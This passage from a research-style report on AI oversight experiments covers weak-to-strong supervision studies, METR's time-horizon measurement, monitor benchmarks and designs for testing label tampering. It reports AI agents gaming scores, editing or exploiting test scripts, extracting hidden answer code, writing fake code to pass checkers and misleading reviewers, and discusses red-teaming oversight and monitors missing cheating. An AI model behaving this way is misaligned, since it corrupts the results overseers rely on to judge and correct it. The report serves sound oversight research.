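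In this example, cutting the submission limit from 1,000 to 100 would remove less than a quarter of the exaggeration. Wen and colleagues found that limits suppressed gaming only when they were very severe, around ten submissions over hundreds of hours. With any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions more carefully and still used the same tricks. The researchers therefore left submissions unlimited and accepted that this made the gaming worse.

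Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified the gamed entries. This makes the 0.97 somewhat more credible, but it doesn't rule out tricks that nobody noticed. The researchers had not predicted any of the tricks they caught before the experiment, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones.

### Which part of the 0.97 is about oversight?

Luck with random seeds is very unlikely to explain the whole improvement. The rise from 0.23 to 0.97 is several times larger than the exaggeration in the example, even with 1,000 runs. The researchers also applied two of the agents' ideas to mathematics and coding, adjusting the settings but not the methods. The best idea had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, about twice the best human-tuned result. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on coding, apparently because it relied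 on the student's initial guesses, which were much less accurate there.

These tests are more informative than the test sets within each task. Every task had one test set that resembled the training data and one that differed from it, such as harder programming problems. In mathematics and coding, methods that exploited patterns in the data did well on both sets. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing on entirely new datasets.

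The least successful test used Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's own training systems. One of the agents' methods improved a measure of helpfulness by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. According to the researchers' own account, this method had a PGR of 0.78 and was not the one that scored 0.97, although Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective method and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the winning method failed in production. The method estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong, combines this with the strong model's own guess, and retrains the student on the result. With Sonnet 4, those guesses were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers suspect that they asked for the guesses badly, since they tried only a forced choice between two letters. The production test shows that a good score on small models may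 not carry over, but it did not directly test the method that scored 0.97.

A more basic problem is that the agents found their methods with the help of correct answers. They never saw the labels directly, but every PGR the server returned contained information about them. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set was "essentially" a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods. People supervising a model whose work they cannot judge would have no such score. The 0.97 is good evidence that an effective method exists for this pair of models and this task, but much weaker evidence that anyone could have found it without the help of correct answers.

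I think the transfer to mathematics and coding is the main result about oversight, because developers could plausibly choose a method on tasks with known answers and then apply it, nearly unchanged, to a task without known answers. The transfer scores are 0.94 for mathematics and 0.47 for coding, and they come from one successful idea and three small datasets. The comparison with the two researchers is mostly about research labour, since nine agents with 800 hours and unlimited scoring can try far more ideas than two people can in a week.

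The study also doesn't show how these methods would handle tampered labels, because the small Qwen model's mistakes were difficulty errors. One of the agents' methods, which reached a PGR of 0.75, keeps the half of the training examples that score highest on several signals, including whether the student's internal representation of an example predicts its weak label and whether similar examples have the same label. This is a sensible way to remove scattered mistakes, but it would tend to keep the false labels from edited test scripts, because those labels follow a pattern.

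### The follow-up on ten alignment failures

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents a different job and guarded the measurements more carefully. Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents each tried to reduce one kind of misbehaviour in a small open model, such as deception, sycophancy or giving in to jailbreaks. The agents aimed to improve three to five public benchmarks at once. For each benchmark $b$, the researchers calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score the training had covered:

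$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

They then combined the results with a geometric mean, which penalizes uneven progress. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 57% but the geometric mean is 40%. A method that makes no progress on any one benchmark scores 0 overall, so an agent gains little by finding a trick that works on only one.

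The agents submitted trained models instead of predictions, and a separate evaluator ran the tests, so the agents could not change one answer at a time and watch the score. Before any training, an agent had to write a short paper describing its method, and it could not revise the paper after seeing the results. An AI monitor read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. A second check compared the code with the paper.

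For each of the ten kinds of misbehaviour, the researchers also kept back a benchmark that the agents never saw. They stored it under a separate user account so that the operating system blocked access, which meant they didn't have to rely on the agents to behave well. The highest-scoring method for each kind of misbehaviour beat the untrained model on this hidden benchmark. The researchers then used the benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to test further, and rightly stopped treating it as an untouched test of that choice. For that they used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke misbehaviour and another judges the responses. Models trained with the chosen methods did better than the untrained ones on almost every comparison.

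Petri is still only a partial replacement for correct labels, because its verdicts come from an AI judge. In a later experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 by working directly to raise its Petri score. It closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released model. That is impressive for 60 hours of work, but because the agent was optimizing the Petri score itself, this result deserves more suspicion than the earlier Petri results.

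The check for side effects was fairly loose. An appendix to an earlier version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* shows that the chosen methods made models worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. All the methods passed, because the check rejected a method only if the drop was clearly larger than chance could explain, which took roughly 11 to 13 points. The researchers note that passing the check rules out a collapse in abilities but does not show that they are unchanged. In the later version, they claim only that the methods "largely" preserve general capability.

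### How much cheating did the monitor miss?

After the runs, Chen and colleagues used another monitor to read all 1,601 records of the agents' work, including their written reasoning. It found cheating in 39 of them, or 2.4%. In 26, an agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and eight involved attempts to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. Some records showed more than one kind of cheating. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its task, through a lucky rerun, and none became a reported result.

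Repeated attempts can inflate a result even when no agent games the score. The agents' best score for each failure was the highest of about 150 on average, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge makes it somewhat too high. The hidden benchmark and Petri give better estimates of the size of the improvement.

The 2.4% figure counts only the cheating that the monitor found. The monitor was a copy of Opus 4.8, so it may have shared some of the agents' blind spots. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor found most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal bad intentions in its written reasoning, but warns that this may not be true of future models. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* similarly observes that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch because they state their intentions, and cautions that techniques tested on such models may not scale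 beyond human ability.

Li and colleagues measured how well monitors can locate cheating. They assembled 169 records of AI research agents that had gamed a score, across 13 tasks, including one based on the April study's environment. A typical record had 264 commands, only one of which was part of the cheating. The researchers scored how well each monitor identified the cheating commands using F1, which combines the share of flagged commands that were part of the cheating with the share of cheating commands that the monitor flagged. The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, averaged about 65 out of 100.

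Opus 5 did not necessarily miss 35% of the cheating, because a monitor also loses points for flagging the wrong command in a record it correctly finds suspicious. Every record contained cheating, so the test did not measure false alarms on honest work. In 128 of the records, another model added artificial cheating afterwards. The other 41 contained real cheating, but Li and colleagues found the candidates with an AI screener, so the benchmark leaves out real cheating too subtle for the screener to detect. The results are still a good reason not to treat a clean report from a monitor as a replacement for labels that agents cannot access.

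### When evaluators find the cheating

Finding the cheating may not be enough to recover the score. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for the software tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

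| How METR treats the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (the standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The rule for scoring cheating can change the measured time horizon substantially. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves two honestly, fails three and cheats on five. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if the evaluators leave out those five tasks, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%, so it is shorter than these tasks under the first two rules and longer under the third.

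According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. So the choice of rule decides whether GPT-5.6 Sol looks ordinary or far ahead of its rivals. Counting cheating as failure is reasonable if the question is how often the model completes tasks within the rules. But it underestimates the model's ability if the model could have solved some of the tasks it cheated on honestly. Even a perfect cheating detector would not supply the missing label, which is what would have happened without the cheating. Leaving out the cheating attempts doesn't solve this, because it removed all the data from several of the most informative long tasks.

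METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress to conclude that the model was probably not far beyond the state of the art. It also thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so even the measured cheating rate may depend partly on the test.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents in a cyber evaluation seemed to be motivated mainly by understanding how the scorer worked.

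METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR would worry more if future models showed far less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to hide it. Hidden cheating would also inflate the time horizon, because METR's standard rule counts only detected cheating as failure. A model that cheated just as often but hid it better would score higher with no improvement in its honest work.

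## Designing experiments that include tampering

To find out how an oversight method copes with tampering, an experimenter has to let some labels go wrong in that way while keeping a correct label that no model can reach. In January 2025 Anthropic proposed a testbed for a slightly broader problem, labels with systematic errors that a model can exploit. The steps, as Anthropic lists them, start from a model and a correct signal, R*:

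1. Put systematic errors into R* on purpose, to get a flawed signal R.
2. Make sure the model understands the errors, for instance by explaining some of them in its prompt.
3. Train the model on R, with or without an oversight method. The method might add a debate to each judgment, or train only on cases where R is very likely to be right.
4. Score the model on R*.

Step 2 effectively tells the model how to cheat because, without it, a good score may only mean that the model has not noticed the errors yet. A more capable model might notice them, and the experiment would not show what happens then.

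### Studies that planted errors

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, came close to following all four steps. They showed a small Qwen model a one-digit addition problem with a user's answer and asked whether the answer was right. Rejecting a wrong answer earned a reward of 1. Accepting it earned a reward that varied from case to case between 0.5 and 1.5, so agreeing with the user sometimes earned a higher reward than telling the truth. Each training prompt described how easily the evaluator was swayed. In the final test, the prompt described an evaluator who could not be swayed, a description the model had never seen in training.

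The model then wrongly accepted answers at a rate of 21.6%, compared with 47.9% after training on the same reward without the descriptions. The 21.6% is an average over nine runs, six of which learned to follow the description while the other three kept agreeing with the user.

The result is also less surprising than it looks, because telling the truth earned more whenever the reward for agreement was below 1. If the rewards were spread evenly, that was about half of the cases, and the model could tell which half from the description. With an edited test script that always passes, a model does not learn when honesty earns more reward. The method also depends on someone describing the flaw, and developers cannot describe an exploit they have not found.

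*Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* describes an experiment with several kinds of error and two oversight methods, based on a simplified version of the party game Codenames. A small Llama model sees six good words and four bad ones and gives a clue. A fixed program guesses words in order of their similarity to the clue and stops at the first bad one. The true score is the number of good words it has guessed by then.

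The model's reward comes from an overseer that estimates this score, and the researchers gave the overseer various flaws. A "negligent" overseer ignores two of the four bad words. A "biased" one considers all four but treats two of them as half as similar to the clue as they are. Both tend to overrate the clue. In the consultancy method, the model lists the words its clue is aiming at, and the overseer only has to judge whether the program will pick them all. In the critiques method, a second model also names bad words that it claims the program will pick first.

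Critiques fully compensated for negligence, although the researchers note that their code guaranteed this. The critiques did not correct the bias, because the overseer checked each one using the same distorted comparison. Tampering seems more like the bias than the negligence, since a critique that points to an edited test log only directs the overseer to a false result.

In some runs, the researchers gave the model extra reward for clues that the flawed overseer rated higher than a flawless one would. They compared the trained model with a simple search that samples eight clues and keeps the one that earns the most reward. The table gives average true scores with the extra reward.

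| Method | Trained model, no uncorrected flaw | Trained model, biased overseer | Search, biased overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer alone | 3.29 | 1.46 | 1.16 |
| Consultancy | 3.11 | 2.38 | 1.13 |
| Critiques | 2.87 | 2.40 | 1.16 |

Both methods seem to protect against much of the damage from bias when judged by the trained model, but the search shows no protection. The comparison is rough because the methods used different reward scales and training lengths, but a method can evidently look robust just because the model in the experiment is bad at finding the flaw.

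One commenter on the study points out that a critique in this game can never be too persuasive, because the best critique names the word that ends the round. In real debates, a critic may object to good work in ways its author finds hard to answer.

Egashira and colleagues also planted errors in their arithmetic experiments and scored the results on a correct signal, but they didn't use an oversight method. The effect depended on which error they planted. When the checker passed anything containing the word "python", accuracy collapsed, as described earlier. When the word was "Certainly", the model mostly put it in front of a correct solution, and accuracy levelled off below its normal peak. The two errors might have seemed interchangeable beforehand, so an experiment with only one planted error could easily mislead.

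### A comparison at equal label accuracy

These studies do not show whether tampering errors are worse than difficulty errors, because they do not compare the two at the same label accuracy. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison, but it would not need any new techniques.

Suppose experimenters have 10,000 programs and know from protected tests which ones work. They prepare several versions of the labels. In each version, 1,000 broken programs have the label "pass" and every other label is correct, so each version is 90% accurate.

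| Version | Which broken programs pass |
|---|---|
| Scattered difficulty errors | A random selection of those that a weak supervisor finds hard to judge |
| Patterned difficulty errors | Hard ones with a kind of bug that the weak supervisor always misses |
| Planted tampering | Easy ones whose test scripts the experimenters have edited |

The experimenters then train the same student on each version, using the same oversight method, and score it on new programs drawn from the same mixture. All the errors have to be false passes. A real weak supervisor would also reject some working programs, but if only the difficulty versions contained such false failures, the experimenters could not tell whether the cause or the direction of the errors explained a difference in scores.

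The experiment uses two difficulty versions because students copy errors they can predict. If the difficulty errors were only scattered, tampering might give a poor result just because its errors were easier to learn.

Another part of the experiment lets the model discover how to tamper. The model writes programs, trains on the test results and can edit the test scripts, while the experimenters check each program against tests the model cannot access. Label accuracy will not stay at 90% in this setup. In a run described by Gupta and Joshi, a model trained on its own majority answers, and the accuracy of the reward fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps while the reward itself kept rising.

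A paired run can control for the number of false passes. The experimenters count the false passes at each step of the discovery run, then give a second model the same number at the same step, but on programs that are hard to judge. This works as long as the second model writes enough broken programs to mislabel. If the discovery run ends up worse, the number of false passes cannot be the reason.

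| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Planted tampering does no more harm than either kind of difficulty error | For fixed labels, ordinary experiments are a fair guide to this method |
| Planted tampering and patterned difficulty errors do equal harm, and scattered errors do less | Predictability matters, and experimenters can study it without any tampering |
| Planted tampering does more harm than patterned difficulty errors | Something about tampering itself matters, perhaps that it corrupts the easy cases on which the method relies |
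| Planted tampering does less harm than patterned difficulty errors | The method can make use of the structure of tampering, or the planted edits are too obvious |
| Discovered tampering does more harm than its paired run | Experiments with fixed labels understate the problem |

A discovery run that goes well is harder to interpret, because the oversight method may have discouraged tampering or the model may never have found the exploit. One of the models in the number-puzzle experiment behaved well until it was trained on a few examples of cheating. Experimenters should therefore repeat a successful run with a model that can already use the exploit, as in step 2 of Anthropic's testbed.

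The same set-up could help answer a question Anthropic leaves open: whether good labels on unrepresentative tasks are more useful than poor labels on representative ones. For the same budget, a developer might afford 2,000 carefully checked labels on easy programs or 10,000 ordinary labels on the programs that matter. The answer could well be different for tampering, since the checked labels would not be corrupted by it but would also provide no examples of it.

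The choice of which cases the developer checks may also matter a good deal. Gupta and Joshi review another study of training on majority answers. In that study, correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented a collapse when the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random.

### Scoring tampered cases separately

Even a well-designed comparison can hide its main result in an average. Suppose that 5% of test cases involve tampering. A student is right on 98% of the other cases and on none of the tampered ones. Its accuracy is 0.95 × 98%, or 93.1%. If the weak supervisor is right 85% of the time and a student trained on correct labels 98% of the time, then

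$$\text{PGR} = \frac{93.1 - 85}{98 - 85} \approx 0.62$$

A PGR of 0.62 would count as a success in most of the experiments described so far. A student that was right on 93.1% of every kind of case would get the same score.

Separate scores for the two kinds of case show the difference. Suppose the weak supervisor also gets every tampered case wrong, so that all of its correct answers fall in the other 95%, where its accuracy is about 89.5%. Suppose too that the student trained on correct labels scores 98% on both kinds. PGR is then 1 on the cases without tampering, where the student trained on the supervisor's labels does as well as the one trained on correct labels, and 0 on the tampered cases, where it does no better than the supervisor.

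The student's average score rises as tampering becomes rarer, even if the student still approves every tampered case. If only 1% of cases involved tampering and the other figures stayed the same, the student would score 97.0% and PGR would be about 0.92.

Separate scores are reliable only if the test set has enough tampered cases. A random test set of 1,000 would contain about 50, and an accuracy of 50% on those would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. With 500 tampered cases, the margin would be about 4 points. Experimenters can include extra tampered cases in the test set and then weight the two scores by how common each kind of case really is.

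They should also report how often the student wrongly alleges tampering. A student that rejected every program would get all the tampered cases right.

### Inserting flaws when nobody knows the answer

Everything so far depends on R*, which is missing for many of the tasks that matter most. In his talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Jan Leike describes a partial workaround. Researchers take an AI system's answer, or the record of an agent's actions, and deliberately insert a flaw. They may not know how good the original was, but the altered version is most likely worse, so they can test whether a judge prefers the original.

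Leike calls these altered versions "tampers", but in this report tampering means interfering with a label. In the altered versions, the researchers put a flaw in the work, and the label is trustworthy because they know what they changed. The same method could still be useful for studying tampering. Experimenters could take the record of an honest agent, add a step in which it edits the test script, and see whether a judge with the usual evidence notices.

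At OpenAI, Leike and colleagues had people put bugs into ChatGPT's answers to coding questions and trained a critic model to find them. The critic missed far fewer bugs than ChatGPT did, but the test bugs came from the same source as the training bugs. The researchers also tried the critic on model-written solutions, some of which failed their tests. People who were not allowed to run the code judged these solutions somewhat more accurately with the critic's help, but the difference was small enough to be noise, and Leike considers the result inconclusive.

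Leike also warns that the kinds of flaw people insert matter a lot and that natural ones are difficult to make. This is the main weakness of every design that plants errors, because people plant the exploits they can think of, while training reinforces any exploit that works. Anthropic raises a similar concern that monitors that read a model's activations may do well on artificial examples but fail on bad behaviour the model produces itself.

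Models can also respond to a planted flaw in ways the experimenters didn't expect. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, the checker only looked for one word, and models wrote fake Python code.

Experimenters can measure part of the problem by developing a method on planted tampering and testing it on tampering that a model discovered. The test covers only exploits they know about, because they have to recognize an exploit to include it in the test set.

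### Training a model to beat the oversight

Researchers can also have a red team search for flaws in the oversight process. In this kind of test, called an adversarial evaluation, the red team trains a model to behave badly and still get good ratings from the overseers. The bad behaviour has to be something others can confirm. For example, if developers fear that a coding model could secretly take control of a server, the red team might train it to delete a particular file there without the overseers noticing. Either act would require access to the server, but anyone can check afterwards whether the file is gone.

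The main advantage is that developers can run the test on the model and in the setting they plan to use, so they don't have to assume that results from small models will carry over. If the red team succeeds, the oversight has a flaw, and the developers can fix it and run the test again.

The extra reward in the Codenames experiment is a small version of this, and Redwood Research's work on the idea inspired it. With an overseer that ignored just one bad word, a moderate extra reward lowered the true score by about 0.65 but the overseer's score by only about 0.05, so the overseer would hardly have noticed that the clues had become much worse.

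A successful attack does not show that ordinary training would find the same weakness, since ordinary training offers no bonus for doing badly. A failed attack shows only that this red team failed with the time and methods it had. The stand-in also has to be about as hard to hide as the failure developers fear. If deleting the file is much harder to hide than taking control of the server, the test will understate the risk.

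The test may also be too harsh for some methods. Ansh Radhakrishnan notes that when a method reads a model's internal activations, the red team can only attack it by shaping those activations. Real scheming models are unlikely to be able to do this so freely, so the method will look weaker than it probably is. A commenter on the post predicts that no weak-to-strong technique will pass this kind of test, but that some techniques that strengthen the supervisor will. If this is right, failures on adversarial evaluations are of little use for comparing weak-to-strong techniques with one another.

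### Telling apart models that behave identically

A red team looks for a difference in behaviour that the overseers have missed. Researchers have also posed a stricter problem, in which two classifiers give the same answer on every available case. One is doing the intended task, and the other is doing something else that happens to match. The researchers have to work out which is which from the models' internal computations.

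Tampering fits this description well because, on trusted cases, a classifier that checks for the diamond always agrees with one that predicts the camera's reading. In the easier version of the problem, researchers may also use unlabelled cases on which the two could disagree, as in Redwood's datasets. In the harder version, they have only cases where the two agree.

A small demonstration of the harder version used short professional biographies. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could succeed by detecting either profession or gender. On a balanced test set, the classifier was 62% accurate for profession and 87% for gender, so it had mostly learned gender.

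The researchers then looked inside the classifier without using the balanced set:

1. They broke its activations down into many separate features, each of which responded to a fairly specific kind of text.
2. They found the 67 features that contributed most to its answers.
3. They read examples of text that activated each feature and judged that 55 of the features concerned gender, such as one that responded to women's names.
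4. They switched those 55 features off.

Accuracy for profession rose to 89%, and to 93% after the researchers retrained the final layer. This matched a classifier trained on balanced data from the start.

Unlike most of the designs above, this one used no correct labels for cases where the two rules disagree, except to score the result. But the task was easy because a feature for women's names is obviously irrelevant to judging someone's profession. A feature for "true" may be almost impossible to distinguish from one for "what a careful person would believe". Tampering with physical measurements may be closer to the easy case, since a model that is only checking for the diamond has little need to represent the state of the cameras.

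The demonstration also used a fixed dataset and a tiny model that nobody had rewarded for hiding anything. Success at this problem would therefore not show that the technique still works on a model rewarded for tampering during training.

### When an ordinary experiment is enough

All this makes experiments slower and more expensive, and researchers can reasonably defend leaving tampering out. Radhakrishnan, writing with help from several Redwood researchers, states explicitly that sandwiching assumes the models are not scheming, and leaves scheming models to the separate adversarial test.

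This order makes sense because a method that cannot cope with a supervisor's honest mistakes is unlikely to be worth an expensive test with tampering as well. For example, researchers can see without a red team that ordinary training on weak labels is not good enough for reward modelling. Failures are also easier to diagnose in an experiment without tampering, because the supervisor's lack of knowledge is the only possible cause.

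Radhakrishnan adds that sandwiching can closely resemble real use. Some tasks that people can judge well may be as hard as those they can't judge. For example, designing secure cryptography might be as difficult as AI safety research, but people have made more progress on it. Developers could run the experiment on such a task with the same model they plan to deploy. Radhakrishnan acknowledges that a scheming model could undermine the experiment by behaving well on tasks it recognizes as checkable.

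The defence is incomplete, however, because a model can edit a test script without scheming. Researchers who rely on the assumption should therefore also say whether the model could affect its labels. If it could not, as in the experiments with fixed labels, the result is sound for settings where the model also cannot affect its labels.

A method that fails without tampering usually need not be tested with it, but methods that address only tampering are an exception. The evidence probe, for instance, needs examples of failed tampering, so it would probably fail in an experiment with only honest mistakes. It would be a mistake to discard it for that reason.
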